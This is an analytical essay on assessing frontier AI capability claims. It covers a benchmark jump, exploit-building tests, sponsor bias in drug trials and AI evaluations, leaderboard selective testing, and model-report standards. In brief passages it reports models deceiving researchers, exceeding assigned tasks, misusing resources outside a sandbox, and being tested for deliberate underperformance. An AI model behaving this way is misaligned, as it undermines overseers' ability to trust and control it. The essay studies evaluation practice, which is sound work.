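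By June, Epoch AI could use newer and harder tests. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and from AISI's simulations and a test of attacks on financial contracts. The difference in how the two analyses combine results probably widened the gap as well. The essay finds a model's lead on each benchmark and takes the median. If five benchmarks put a model 0, 0, 1, 7 and 9 months ahead, the median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the two largest leads were only 2 months. Epoch AI fits all its benchmarks together, so benchmarks on which strong models still score differently have more influence.

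Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the model that Anthropic's partners received, because it relies more on that version and on tests that could measure its abilities. The estimate's interval is wide, and a different set of about fifteen benchmarks could shift the result within that interval. The essay was right, though, that the public numbers in May didn't show a lead over GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 was also above Epoch AI's trend, so the whole field may have sped up. AISI measures the pace of progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that faster trend. AISI didn't know whether this was an isolated break or the start of a new, even faster trend.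 Its test was also running out of hard tasks. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Mythos Preview made little difference to the trend for software tasks in general. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length was doubling every 4.2 months without the model and every 4 months with it.

### The Firefox test

The clearest evidence of a new kind of ability came from Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview turned known crashes into working attacks far more often than Opus 4.6. It could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

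The main criticism is that the test left out defences a real attacker would have to get past. The models attacked the part of Firefox that runs scripts, without the sandbox that normally confines it or several other layers of protection. Anthropic stated this in its description of the test, but readers who saw only the chart could easily conclude that the model can break into an ordinary user's browser, which the result doesn't show.

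The missing defences matter less for a comparison, because every model had the same advantage. How much the difference would shrink in a fully protected browser depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose the new model succeeds at this first stage 70% of the time and the old one 1%, and that either then has a 1% chance of getting past the remaining defences. Their overall chances are 0.7% and 0.01%. The new model is still 70 times as likely to succeed, but the difference has shrunk from 69 percentage points to 0.69.

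Some other tests do include defences. ExploitBench leaves standard protections on, and Mythos Preview improved greatly there, although that test doesn't require escaping the browser's sandbox either. In a separate exercise, outside testers asked the model to break out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox, and it found no new way to do so. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

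These results are evidence of a step change in the model's ability to build attacks from known flaws when defences are weakened. They do not establish how much more dangerous the model made the internet for people with up-to-date software.

### Whether earlier models could have found the same flaws

Anthropic also claimed a step change in finding flaws, but the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for this skill, so it counted the serious flaws published by 21 large organisations. The number exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May.

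That is a striking rise, but it coincided with a large increase in spending. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. May's figure was about 3.6 times the earlier average. That could result from the same spending on a model that finds 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar, or from triple the spending on a model that finds 20% more per dollar.

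A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same programs and the same budget, then count the flaws that human experts confirm. None of the evidence Epoch AI collected came from such a test, so the case has to rely on less direct comparisons.

The security company AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Those models might not have found the flaws themselves, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than searching a whole program for one. False alarms also matter. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 sections of a program has a serious flaw, and that a model recognises 90% of such flaws. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound sections, experts must check about 50 false reports for each real flaw, compared with about one if the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

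The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had Mythos Preview search their code. It found one minor flaw and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. This is an expert's direct comparison, but curl is an unusual case. It is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had already examined it. Those checks may already have eliminated the flaws that would have shown a difference between models.

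Glasswing partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though it found no entirely new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Neither report shows how much Mythos Preview contributed on its own.

Epoch AI seems right that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new one's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Those improvements could save defenders a lot of time. Anthropic made a different and more dramatic claim, which a company has obvious reasons to prefer.

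### What caused the jump

A jump in capability would be more alarming if AI had caused it, because each model might then speed up the development of the next. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns this risk, and the company gave several reasons for thinking that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. In interviews with the company, the staff responsible for the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic admitted that this was its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the details are secret.

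It also surveyed technical staff, who on average felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Research also needs computing power, so the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. The survey is the weak point because people can badly misjudge their own speed, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

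*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by Mowshowitz, offers the simpler explanation that Mythos is larger than Opus and Anthropic had found out how to use the extra size. Opus 4.7 fits this view because it was only 1.0 point above the old line. Opus 4.8 fits it too, since Anthropic placed it between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and later described it as on trend.

### A jump or a new slope

We can use the scores of later models to tell a single jump from a change of slope. The table shows how far each model scored above the old trend line. The first two figures are Anthropic's. The others are rough calculations that extend the line at 13.6 points a year and ignore small score changes from Anthropic's updates to its index.

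| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI points above the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | about 5 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, so Anthropic described its progress as following the old trend, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and also found results consistent with progress roughly on trend. If progress had become 4.3 times as fast, Mythos 5 would have been about 13 points above the line, well outside its margin of error.

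A smaller change is harder to rule out. If the slope had doubled in April, Opus 5 would have been about 10 points above the line, which is just inside its interval of roughly 1 to 10. Opus 5 was also the first Opus model clearly above the trend, so size alone no longer explains the jump. Anthropic saw no further acceleration in July but called the evidence inconclusive.

By November the public index gave more reason to suspect a change. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that the new record was above the earlier trend. Within about a week, it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the record.

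At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. But a gap between two records isn't a lead over the trend, because the trend also rises between their release dates. GPT-5, which the index fixes at 150, allows a longer comparison. It came out in August 2025, and growth of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 168 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points higher, which corresponds to 19 points a year. Like Anthropic's slope ratio, this calculation is weak because it uses only two models, though a single unusual model distorts the result much less over fifteen months than over two months. Two companies also reached the same level almost together, which a jump confined to one developer would not explain.

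The strongest sign of a faster trend doesn't come from benchmarks at all. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, developers train it to predict text, and they measure its errors by a quantity called loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Better predictions lower the loss. When the loss falls by 0.1, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises by about 10%.

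*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, reports this loss for successive models, measured on OpenAI's own computer code. METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing used in training, would suggest a slowdown. In a simple version, loss falls by a fixed percentage each time training compute grows by a fixed factor, so if compute grows steadily, loss falls by less each year. A sevenfold acceleration therefore departs much further from this expectation than from a straight line.

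Loss also has no pass mark and doesn't saturate as a benchmark does, so it avoids the problem that made Mythos Preview hard to place. But these figures cover only one company's models and one kind of text, and which new tasks a model will be able to do can't be predicted from a fall in loss. The sevenfold figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's ratio of 4.3, because the two scales have no common unit. If the faster fall in loss carries over to finished models, the best scores on the public index should keep rising by clearly more than 14 points a year through 2027.

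## Sponsor bias in medicine and in AI

METR calculated the sevenfold acceleration from figures that OpenAI chose to publish about its own models. Most other evidence about a new model also comes from the company that sells it. Medical researchers know this problem well, because manufacturers pay for many trials of their own drugs. Sponsor bias is the tendency of studies to favour the product of whoever pays for them.

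Sponsor bias can occur without fraud (inventing or altering data). Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a useless drug and publishes only the three in which patients happened to improve most. Every published number is true, but readers will think the drug works.

The company in this example creates publication bias, which arises when a study's result affects whether anyone publishes it. Publication bias is one cause of sponsor bias, but a company can also get a favourable result by choosing a weak comparator. Publication bias can occur without a sponsor if journals prefer striking results. Researchers have a conflict of interest when they would gain from a particular result. They may still report the opposite result, and declaring the conflict doesn't prove or remove bias.

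### What sponsored drug trials find

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Its search for papers ended in 2015, and it was still the version on Cochrane's website in August 2026.

| Finding | How often in industry-sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% interval | Papers |
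|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of the studies without industry sponsorship had favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The review describes the results on harms as similar, but they come from four papers, which are too few to tell.

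Industry-sponsored studies did as well as others on standard quality checks, and better on blinding (concealing who gets which treatment), so lower quality on those checks can't explain the bias. A company can run a careful trial but choose the question because the answer will probably suit it.

A sponsor can make its product look better by choosing an easy comparator. *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics* (Seidler, Hunter and colleagues, 2019) examined all 1,433 trials registered in an Australian and New Zealand registry in 2017. Of the 300 with industry involvement, 40% used an active comparator, compared with 58% of the rest. The registry lists trials whether or not their results are published, so selective publication can't explain this gap. But the study did not adjust for the fact that companies run more early-stage trials, which may have less need of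 an active comparator.

*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in 157 trials from three leading journals. The main result was positive in 85% of the industry-funded trials and 67% of the others. Probably 68% of the industry-funded trials used a placebo or no comparator, against 49% of the others. The paper's text gives the first figure as 78%, but the counts in its table give 68%, and its statistical test fits those counts.

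Comparing a drug with another drug instead of a placebo doesn't remove the bias. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) covers 192 trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another drug. The newer statin was the test drug. Among the 95 trials with industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its manufacturer, rather than another company, funded the trial (95% interval 4 to 93). The odds of a conclusion favouring it were about 35 times as high. If results favoured the test drug in 20% of the trials funded by other companies, an odds ratio of 20 would mean that they favoured it in 83% of the trials funded by its manufacturer.

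When Bero and colleagues compared all industry-funded trials with the rest, they found no significant difference. A likely reason is that the makers of the older drugs funded some of the trials, and their bias worked against the newer drugs. Looking only at whether industry funded a trial would therefore have hidden the very large effect of which company paid. Many of the remaining trials also named no funder, so some of them may have had industry money too.

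### The same drugs under different funders

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of funding, because companies may pay for trials of better drugs or compare their drugs against worse ones. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders.

The drug company Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later funded trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. With so few trials, a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would occur by chance about 12% of the time if funding made no difference.

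Oostrom therefore combined 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment groups. All were randomised and double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who got which drug. In simplified form, the model is

y = α + β × sponsored + γX + G + error

Here y is how well a drug did relative to the placebo or the least effective drug in the trial, in standard deviations. The variable "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved in the trial and 0 if not. X covers the year and the scale on which doctors rated patients. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pair, so the model compares trials of Effexor against Prozac only with each other.

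The sponsorship effect, β, was 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.27. The average drug was 0.35 standard deviations better than its comparator, so sponsorship made a drug look about 49% more effective. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in their trial, compared with an average chance of 39%.

Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo show what this means for patients:

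| | Improved on paroxetine | Improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect here is the difference between the two differences, or 14 points.

The effect was larger where the funding differed only between companies (0.25 on an average of 0.30), since each company then has a reason to favour its own drug. It was smaller (0.10) when Oostrom gave more weight to larger trials. The estimate for antipsychotics alone was not significantly different from zero.

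To find the cause, Oostrom first looked at how companies designed their trials. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and adjusting for these hardly changed the result. She estimated that the design features she could observe explained 4% of the effect, with an interval from −38% to 45%. These findings are consistent with the excessive doses of haloperidol in schizophrenia trials, because those doses mainly exaggerated side effects, whereas Oostrom measured benefits. Her comparison also would not detect an unsuitable dose that every funder used.

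Selective publication matters more and probably explains most of the sponsorship effect, though its exact share depends on how many trials are missing. For sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely. For unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points and not significant. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. But of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in her data. If three more trials are missing for each unpublished trial she had, the reduction is about 50%. If three are missing for every trial in the data, published or not, and all the missing ones resemble the unpublished ones, the reduction is about 90%, but that figure needs strong assumptions.

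The effect also fell from 0.22 to about 0.07 after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

These findings apply to AI only to the extent that developers control the tests, gain from the results and don't expect outsiders to repeat the work.

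AI developers control how their models are compared with others. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developer had copied some or all of the scores for competing models. Only eight developers had rerun the other models under the same conditions, and only eight reports included any third-party test. The reports also made 73 claims that a new feature of the model's design or training was an improvement or advance. They gave no comparison for 34 of these claims, and supported only 19 by comparing models with and without the feature while holding size and training data equal. AI models extracted the data from the reports, so individual counts may be slightly off. Developers of closed models may also behave differently.

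Copying a competitor's score can be fair to the competitor, because the score often comes from the competitor itself, which had a strong incentive to choose good conditions. Rerunning the competitor's model makes the test more equal, but it also gives the developer a chance to run that model badly.

Developers also decide which benchmarks to report. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, Chan noticed it reported only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic used for Claude 3. He suspected GPT-4o did worse on the missing four, but he had no scores to confirm it.

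The choice of statistical method can matter as much. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped students and experts with five parts of making a biological weapon. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five. According to Chan, the combined improvement was statistically significant, but OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests and applied the usual correction, which lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.01. It then reported no significant effect. The correction is a legitimate way to avoid false alarms, but a false alarm about danger is also the error that harms a developer most.

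The third condition only partly holds. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to a figure Oostrom cites, whereas an outsider with ordinary access to a model can run a public benchmark in days. But outsiders can't repeat tests that use a developer's private questions or a helpful-only version of the model, and few could afford a trial like the one with 153 laboratory novices. We should therefore expect less bias in public benchmark scores than in evidence about dangerous capabilities, much of which comes from private tests.

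### Models that grade themselves

AI also has a possible source of bias that medicine lacks, because developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a model can even grade its own.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, includes a measure of self-preference. It takes the gap between the score a model gives itself and the average score it gives other models, then subtracts the same gap in other judges' scores. If a model gives itself 7 and the others 5, while other judges give it 6.5 and the others 5.5, its self-preference is 2 − 1 = 1 point. The method resembles Oostrom's in that the subtractions remove both the judge's general strictness and the model's real quality.

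OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a self-preference of 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the two best models on the leaderboard. It also ranked another OpenAI model second of nine, while the other two judges ranked that model fourth. xAI's Grok 4.5 had a self-preference of only 0.11 points. The judges were not told which model wrote each answer, but a model may give higher scores to answers in a style like its own.

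*SemVerBench* (2026) tested models on rules about software versions, using questions written by models from several developers. No model did significantly better on questions from its own developer's models, and Google's Gemini did significantly worse. But each model had 60 questions from its own developer's models and 120 from other developers' models. With those numbers, a model that scores about 80% would have to do roughly 12 points better on its own developer's questions for the difference to be significant, so the test could easily have missed smaller biases.

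### Incentives that point both ways

A drug company wants its drug to look effective and safe, and trials measure benefits and side effects separately. For an AI model, the same score can measure both benefit and risk. A high score for finding software flaws is a reason to buy the model and also a reason to restrict it. The developer may want customers to see a large advance over the last model and regulators to see only a small increase in risk.

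A developer can also benefit from saying its model is dangerous. Anthropic gave up sales by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which is a reason to believe its warnings. But the warnings also advertised the model to potential customers as exceptionally powerful. We can't tell from the announcement how much Anthropic was motivated by safety and how much by publicity.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, points out that a company may gain credibility by making a result sound more certain than it is, or protect itself by making the result sound less certain. For example, it might call a worrying score "inconclusive" because the test had flaws. The flaws may be real, as they seem to have been in Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, but a developer has less reason to look for flaws in a test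 with a reassuring result.

A claim therefore deserves more suspicion when it helps the developer with the intended audience and more trust when it hurts the developer, so readers can't correct for sponsor bias in AI by marking down every score.

When a company compares a new model with its own earlier one, it can inflate both scores equally and the gap between them will still be accurate. But the company usually wants customers to move to the new model, so it has more reason to look for test conditions that favor that one.

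### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best direct evidence of selective testing by AI developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and developers advertise high rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests. It found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the same three months. According to the paper's conference version, Meta made one model public, which took second place. Meta also admitted that it had promoted scores from a different version than the one it gave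 to outside developers, according to the news site BusinessGhana.

The best of several scores is partly due to luck, as Singh and colleagues showed by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two. LMArena, the organisation behind the website, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who is allowed to pick the higher score benefits from this kind of error.

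It is harder to say how much developers gained. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from simulations, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose that the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and that each measured score has a standard error of s. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 measured scores will on average exceed the versions' mean by about

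2.0 × √(τ² + s²)

Only the fraction s² / (τ² + s²) of that lead is luck. The rest is real, because the developer also tends to pick a better version. The margins of error in the experiment with identical models suggest that s is about 11 points.

| True spread between versions (τ) | Lead of the best score over the average version | Part due to luck | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 points | 22 | 0 |
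| 20 | 46 points | 11 | 35 |
| 40 | 83 points | 6 | 77 |

LMArena is therefore right that a large gain must come mostly from real differences between versions. But those differences are in how well a version pleases the site's voters, which may not be what other users need. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with more data from the site, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, so the result may not hold for human votes.

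LMArena also argues that the effect of luck on a score disappears as new votes come in after release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. But if a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and the score counts all votes equally, 60% of the boost from luck will remain after 2,000 new votes.

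Singh and colleagues also found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit several. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit more than one version. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address what he considered the main problem, that the other versions' scores stayed secret.

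Both sides had something to gain. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its own product. Neither side disputes the central fact that developers could test many versions and publish one score. In Oostrom's terms, the other 26 versions are like unpublished trials, except that each trial tested a slightly different drug.

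### Developers' scores and independent scores

If developers' scores were badly inflated, outsiders who ran the same tests should get lower scores. Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, match independent results. This is good evidence against large exaggeration, but it can't rule out a bias of a few points, because one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% when only the prompt and similar settings changed.

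There have been exceptions. Anthropic reported 65% on this test for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an error of about 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings. Anthropic may have chosen its settings for innocent reasons, but a developer can also try several settings and report the best result.

The gap was larger for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, after letting the model compute for an unusually long time. When Epoch AI tested the released model in 2025, it measured about 10%. Both numbers may be correct, but customers could not buy a model that performed as well as OpenAI had announced.

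FrontierMath also shows why a conflict of interest is different from bias. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had secretly funded the benchmark. Epoch AI, which built it, disclosed the funding only after the o3 announcement, yet it published a score less than half of OpenAI's. The late disclosure was still a serious fault, because readers could not take the funding into account when they first saw OpenAI's result.

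Such connections are not unusual. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells training data, ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. The paper doesn't show that Scale AI favoured them, but an evaluator in this position could profit by designing tests that suit its clients.

### Bad results that developers acted on

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5's misuse of resources outside its sandbox and its lower score on the long-form virology task. But Anthropic published the sandbox figure alongside a much better one for Mythos 5.2, so it also helped advertise the new model.

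OpenAI gave up more when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

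This is strong evidence that developers' safety tests are not only for show. OpenAI ran tests that its own product could fail, and gave up a release when it did. But a company can take its tests seriously when deciding whether to release a model and still present the results of released models favourably. Drug companies also abandon drugs that fail in trials, yet Oostrom still found a large sponsorship effect. Outsiders also cannot tell how many other models narrowly met the same standard.

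### What an estimate for AI would need

No one seems to have published an estimate like Oostrom's for AI. The nearest equivalent is Epoch AI's comparison of the GPQA scores developers reported with the scores from its own runs, for models released between 2023 and 2025. It covers only one benchmark and each developer's best model, so it can show whether developers exaggerate a score but not whether they choose tests that favor their models.

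A fuller estimate would require testers with different interests to run the same two models on the same benchmark. In this invented example, the developer of model A, the developer of model B and a neutral tester each test both models.

| Tester | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of A | 78% | 70% | +8 points |
| Neutral tester | 75% | 73% | +2 points |
| Developer of B | 74% | 75% | −1 point |

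Compared with the neutral tester, A's developer favours its own model by 6 points and B's developer favours its own by 3, so the two developers disagree by 9 points. Oostrom's effect was larger when she compared only companies with one another for the same reason.

One such case proves little, because testers' results also differ for other reasons. If those differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, researchers would need about 70 independent pairs of models, each pair tested by both a developer and an outsider, to detect an average bias of 2 points. They would also have to record the exact model version, harness and computing budget.

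Data of this kind are scarce because few developers rerun their competitors' models, and copying a competitor's score adds no second measurement. When a company compares a new model with its predecessor, even rerunning both can't show whether it favoured the newer one, because it has an interest in each. Only outside tests of both models can show that.

These comparisons would also miss anything developers choose not to publish. Selective publication was probably the main cause of the bias in drug trials, and Oostrom could estimate its effect because she had some unpublished trials and a public registry of the rest. To do the same for AI, researchers would need a list of the tests each developer ran before a release, including those left out of the system card, and at present only the developers have one.

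## What a model report should state

Developers could publish that list themselves, and a model report is the obvious place for it. Some reports have improved a lot since 2025, but anyone comparing two models may still have to search for basic facts, such as who ran a test and how many times.

### Current practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers had reported by July 2025. It lists at least ten chemical and biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson described a safety report as "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a card. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was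 more than 90 pages long.

Even a long report can be hard to use for comparing models. The table lists seven things a reader needs to know, with examples of a clear answer and a gap for each.

| Question | Clear answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Did an earlier model take the same test? | Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on hacking | No group used an earlier model in the chemistry trial of Mythos 5 |
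| Which version produced the result? | METR identifies the early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that it tested | Meta promoted Llama 4 with scores from a different version than the one it gave developers |
| Were the conditions equal? | Anthropic states that Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had safeguards on unless a note says otherwise | OpenAI mentions missing safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol but not whether GPT-6 Astra had them |
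| How large is the error? | Anthropic gives a 95% interval for Mythos Preview's score on its capability index | The long-form virology scores of 0.81 and 0.79 have no margin of error in the card's text |
| What is the baseline for risk? | Anthropic's CB-2 threshold refers to the AI models of 2023 | Its CB-1 threshold has no stated baseline |
| Who ran the test? | METR states that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could edit its summary | Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety's part in a virology test of Mythos 5 only after release |
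| Which tests did the developer drop? | Anthropic explained in July why it no longer used CyberGym | OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement covered only six of ten standard benchmarks |

The comparison model can also change from test to test. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic compares the model with Mythos 5.1 on biology, with Opus 5 on harmless responses, and with both on hacking and simulated influence campaigns. Either choice can be justified, since Mythos 5.1 belongs to a more capable class and Opus 5 is the model that Opus 5.5 replaces. But a developer that chooses the comparison model after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one. Readers could rule this out if every risk test included both. Anthropic did include some unflattering results, such as a set of tests in which Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model.

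Even a difference in conditions that is labelled can be hard to interpret. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance work, Anthropic gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. It marks only the first score "High effort", a setting below the maximum. This setting may not have held the new model back, because more effort doesn't always help. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected its card for that model to say that the model had done best on a test called Vending-Bench at high effort, not maximum effort.

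OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that bear on a risk threshold from "additional informational assessments". That helps readers see which results matter for the decision, especially if OpenAI sorts the tests before it knows the scores. But the resulting ratings are too coarse for comparing models. OpenAI first gave its Critical cybersecurity rating, which means a very high level of capability, to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so the rating doesn't show whether the newer models are better at hacking.

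Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and one on whether the model deliberately underperformed. One of its findings is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". That finding is informative only if readers know how large an acceleration Google could have missed.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on human trials. McCaslin's group argues that model reports look like scientific papers but often lack the details other scientists would need to check them. For example, when OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed a published benchmark on laboratory protocols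 from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers then needed to know exactly what had changed.

The checklist has 28 items in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test concerns, a sample question, and the scores that would establish or rule out the capability |
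| Construction and grading | The number of questions, how people or models graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, its active safeguards, and the methods used to bring out its abilities |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people performed, or another point of comparison if a human baseline is unsuitable |
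| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have falsified it, the time allowed for interpreting results, and any notable disagreements |

Some items are alternatives, so a test with human graders and a human baseline has to meet only 23 of them. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

Outsiders can use the checklist to score model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised example. The Future of Life Institute had graded real reports a month earlier, but with much broader labels, such as a "high" or "moderate" level of detail.

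STREAM is better suited to claims about one model's abilities than to claims that a new model is better or safer than an old one. A developer with a human baseline could meet every applicable item without testing an earlier model. The checklist also has no item for tests that the developer ran but left out of the report.

### Thresholds that no result clearly crosses

The STREAM item on falsification is hard to satisfy if the developer's safety framework doesn't define what would be unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

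A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying one another. Copying would help less with analysing and evaluating risk, where the combined best practices reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The study scored written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score suggests.

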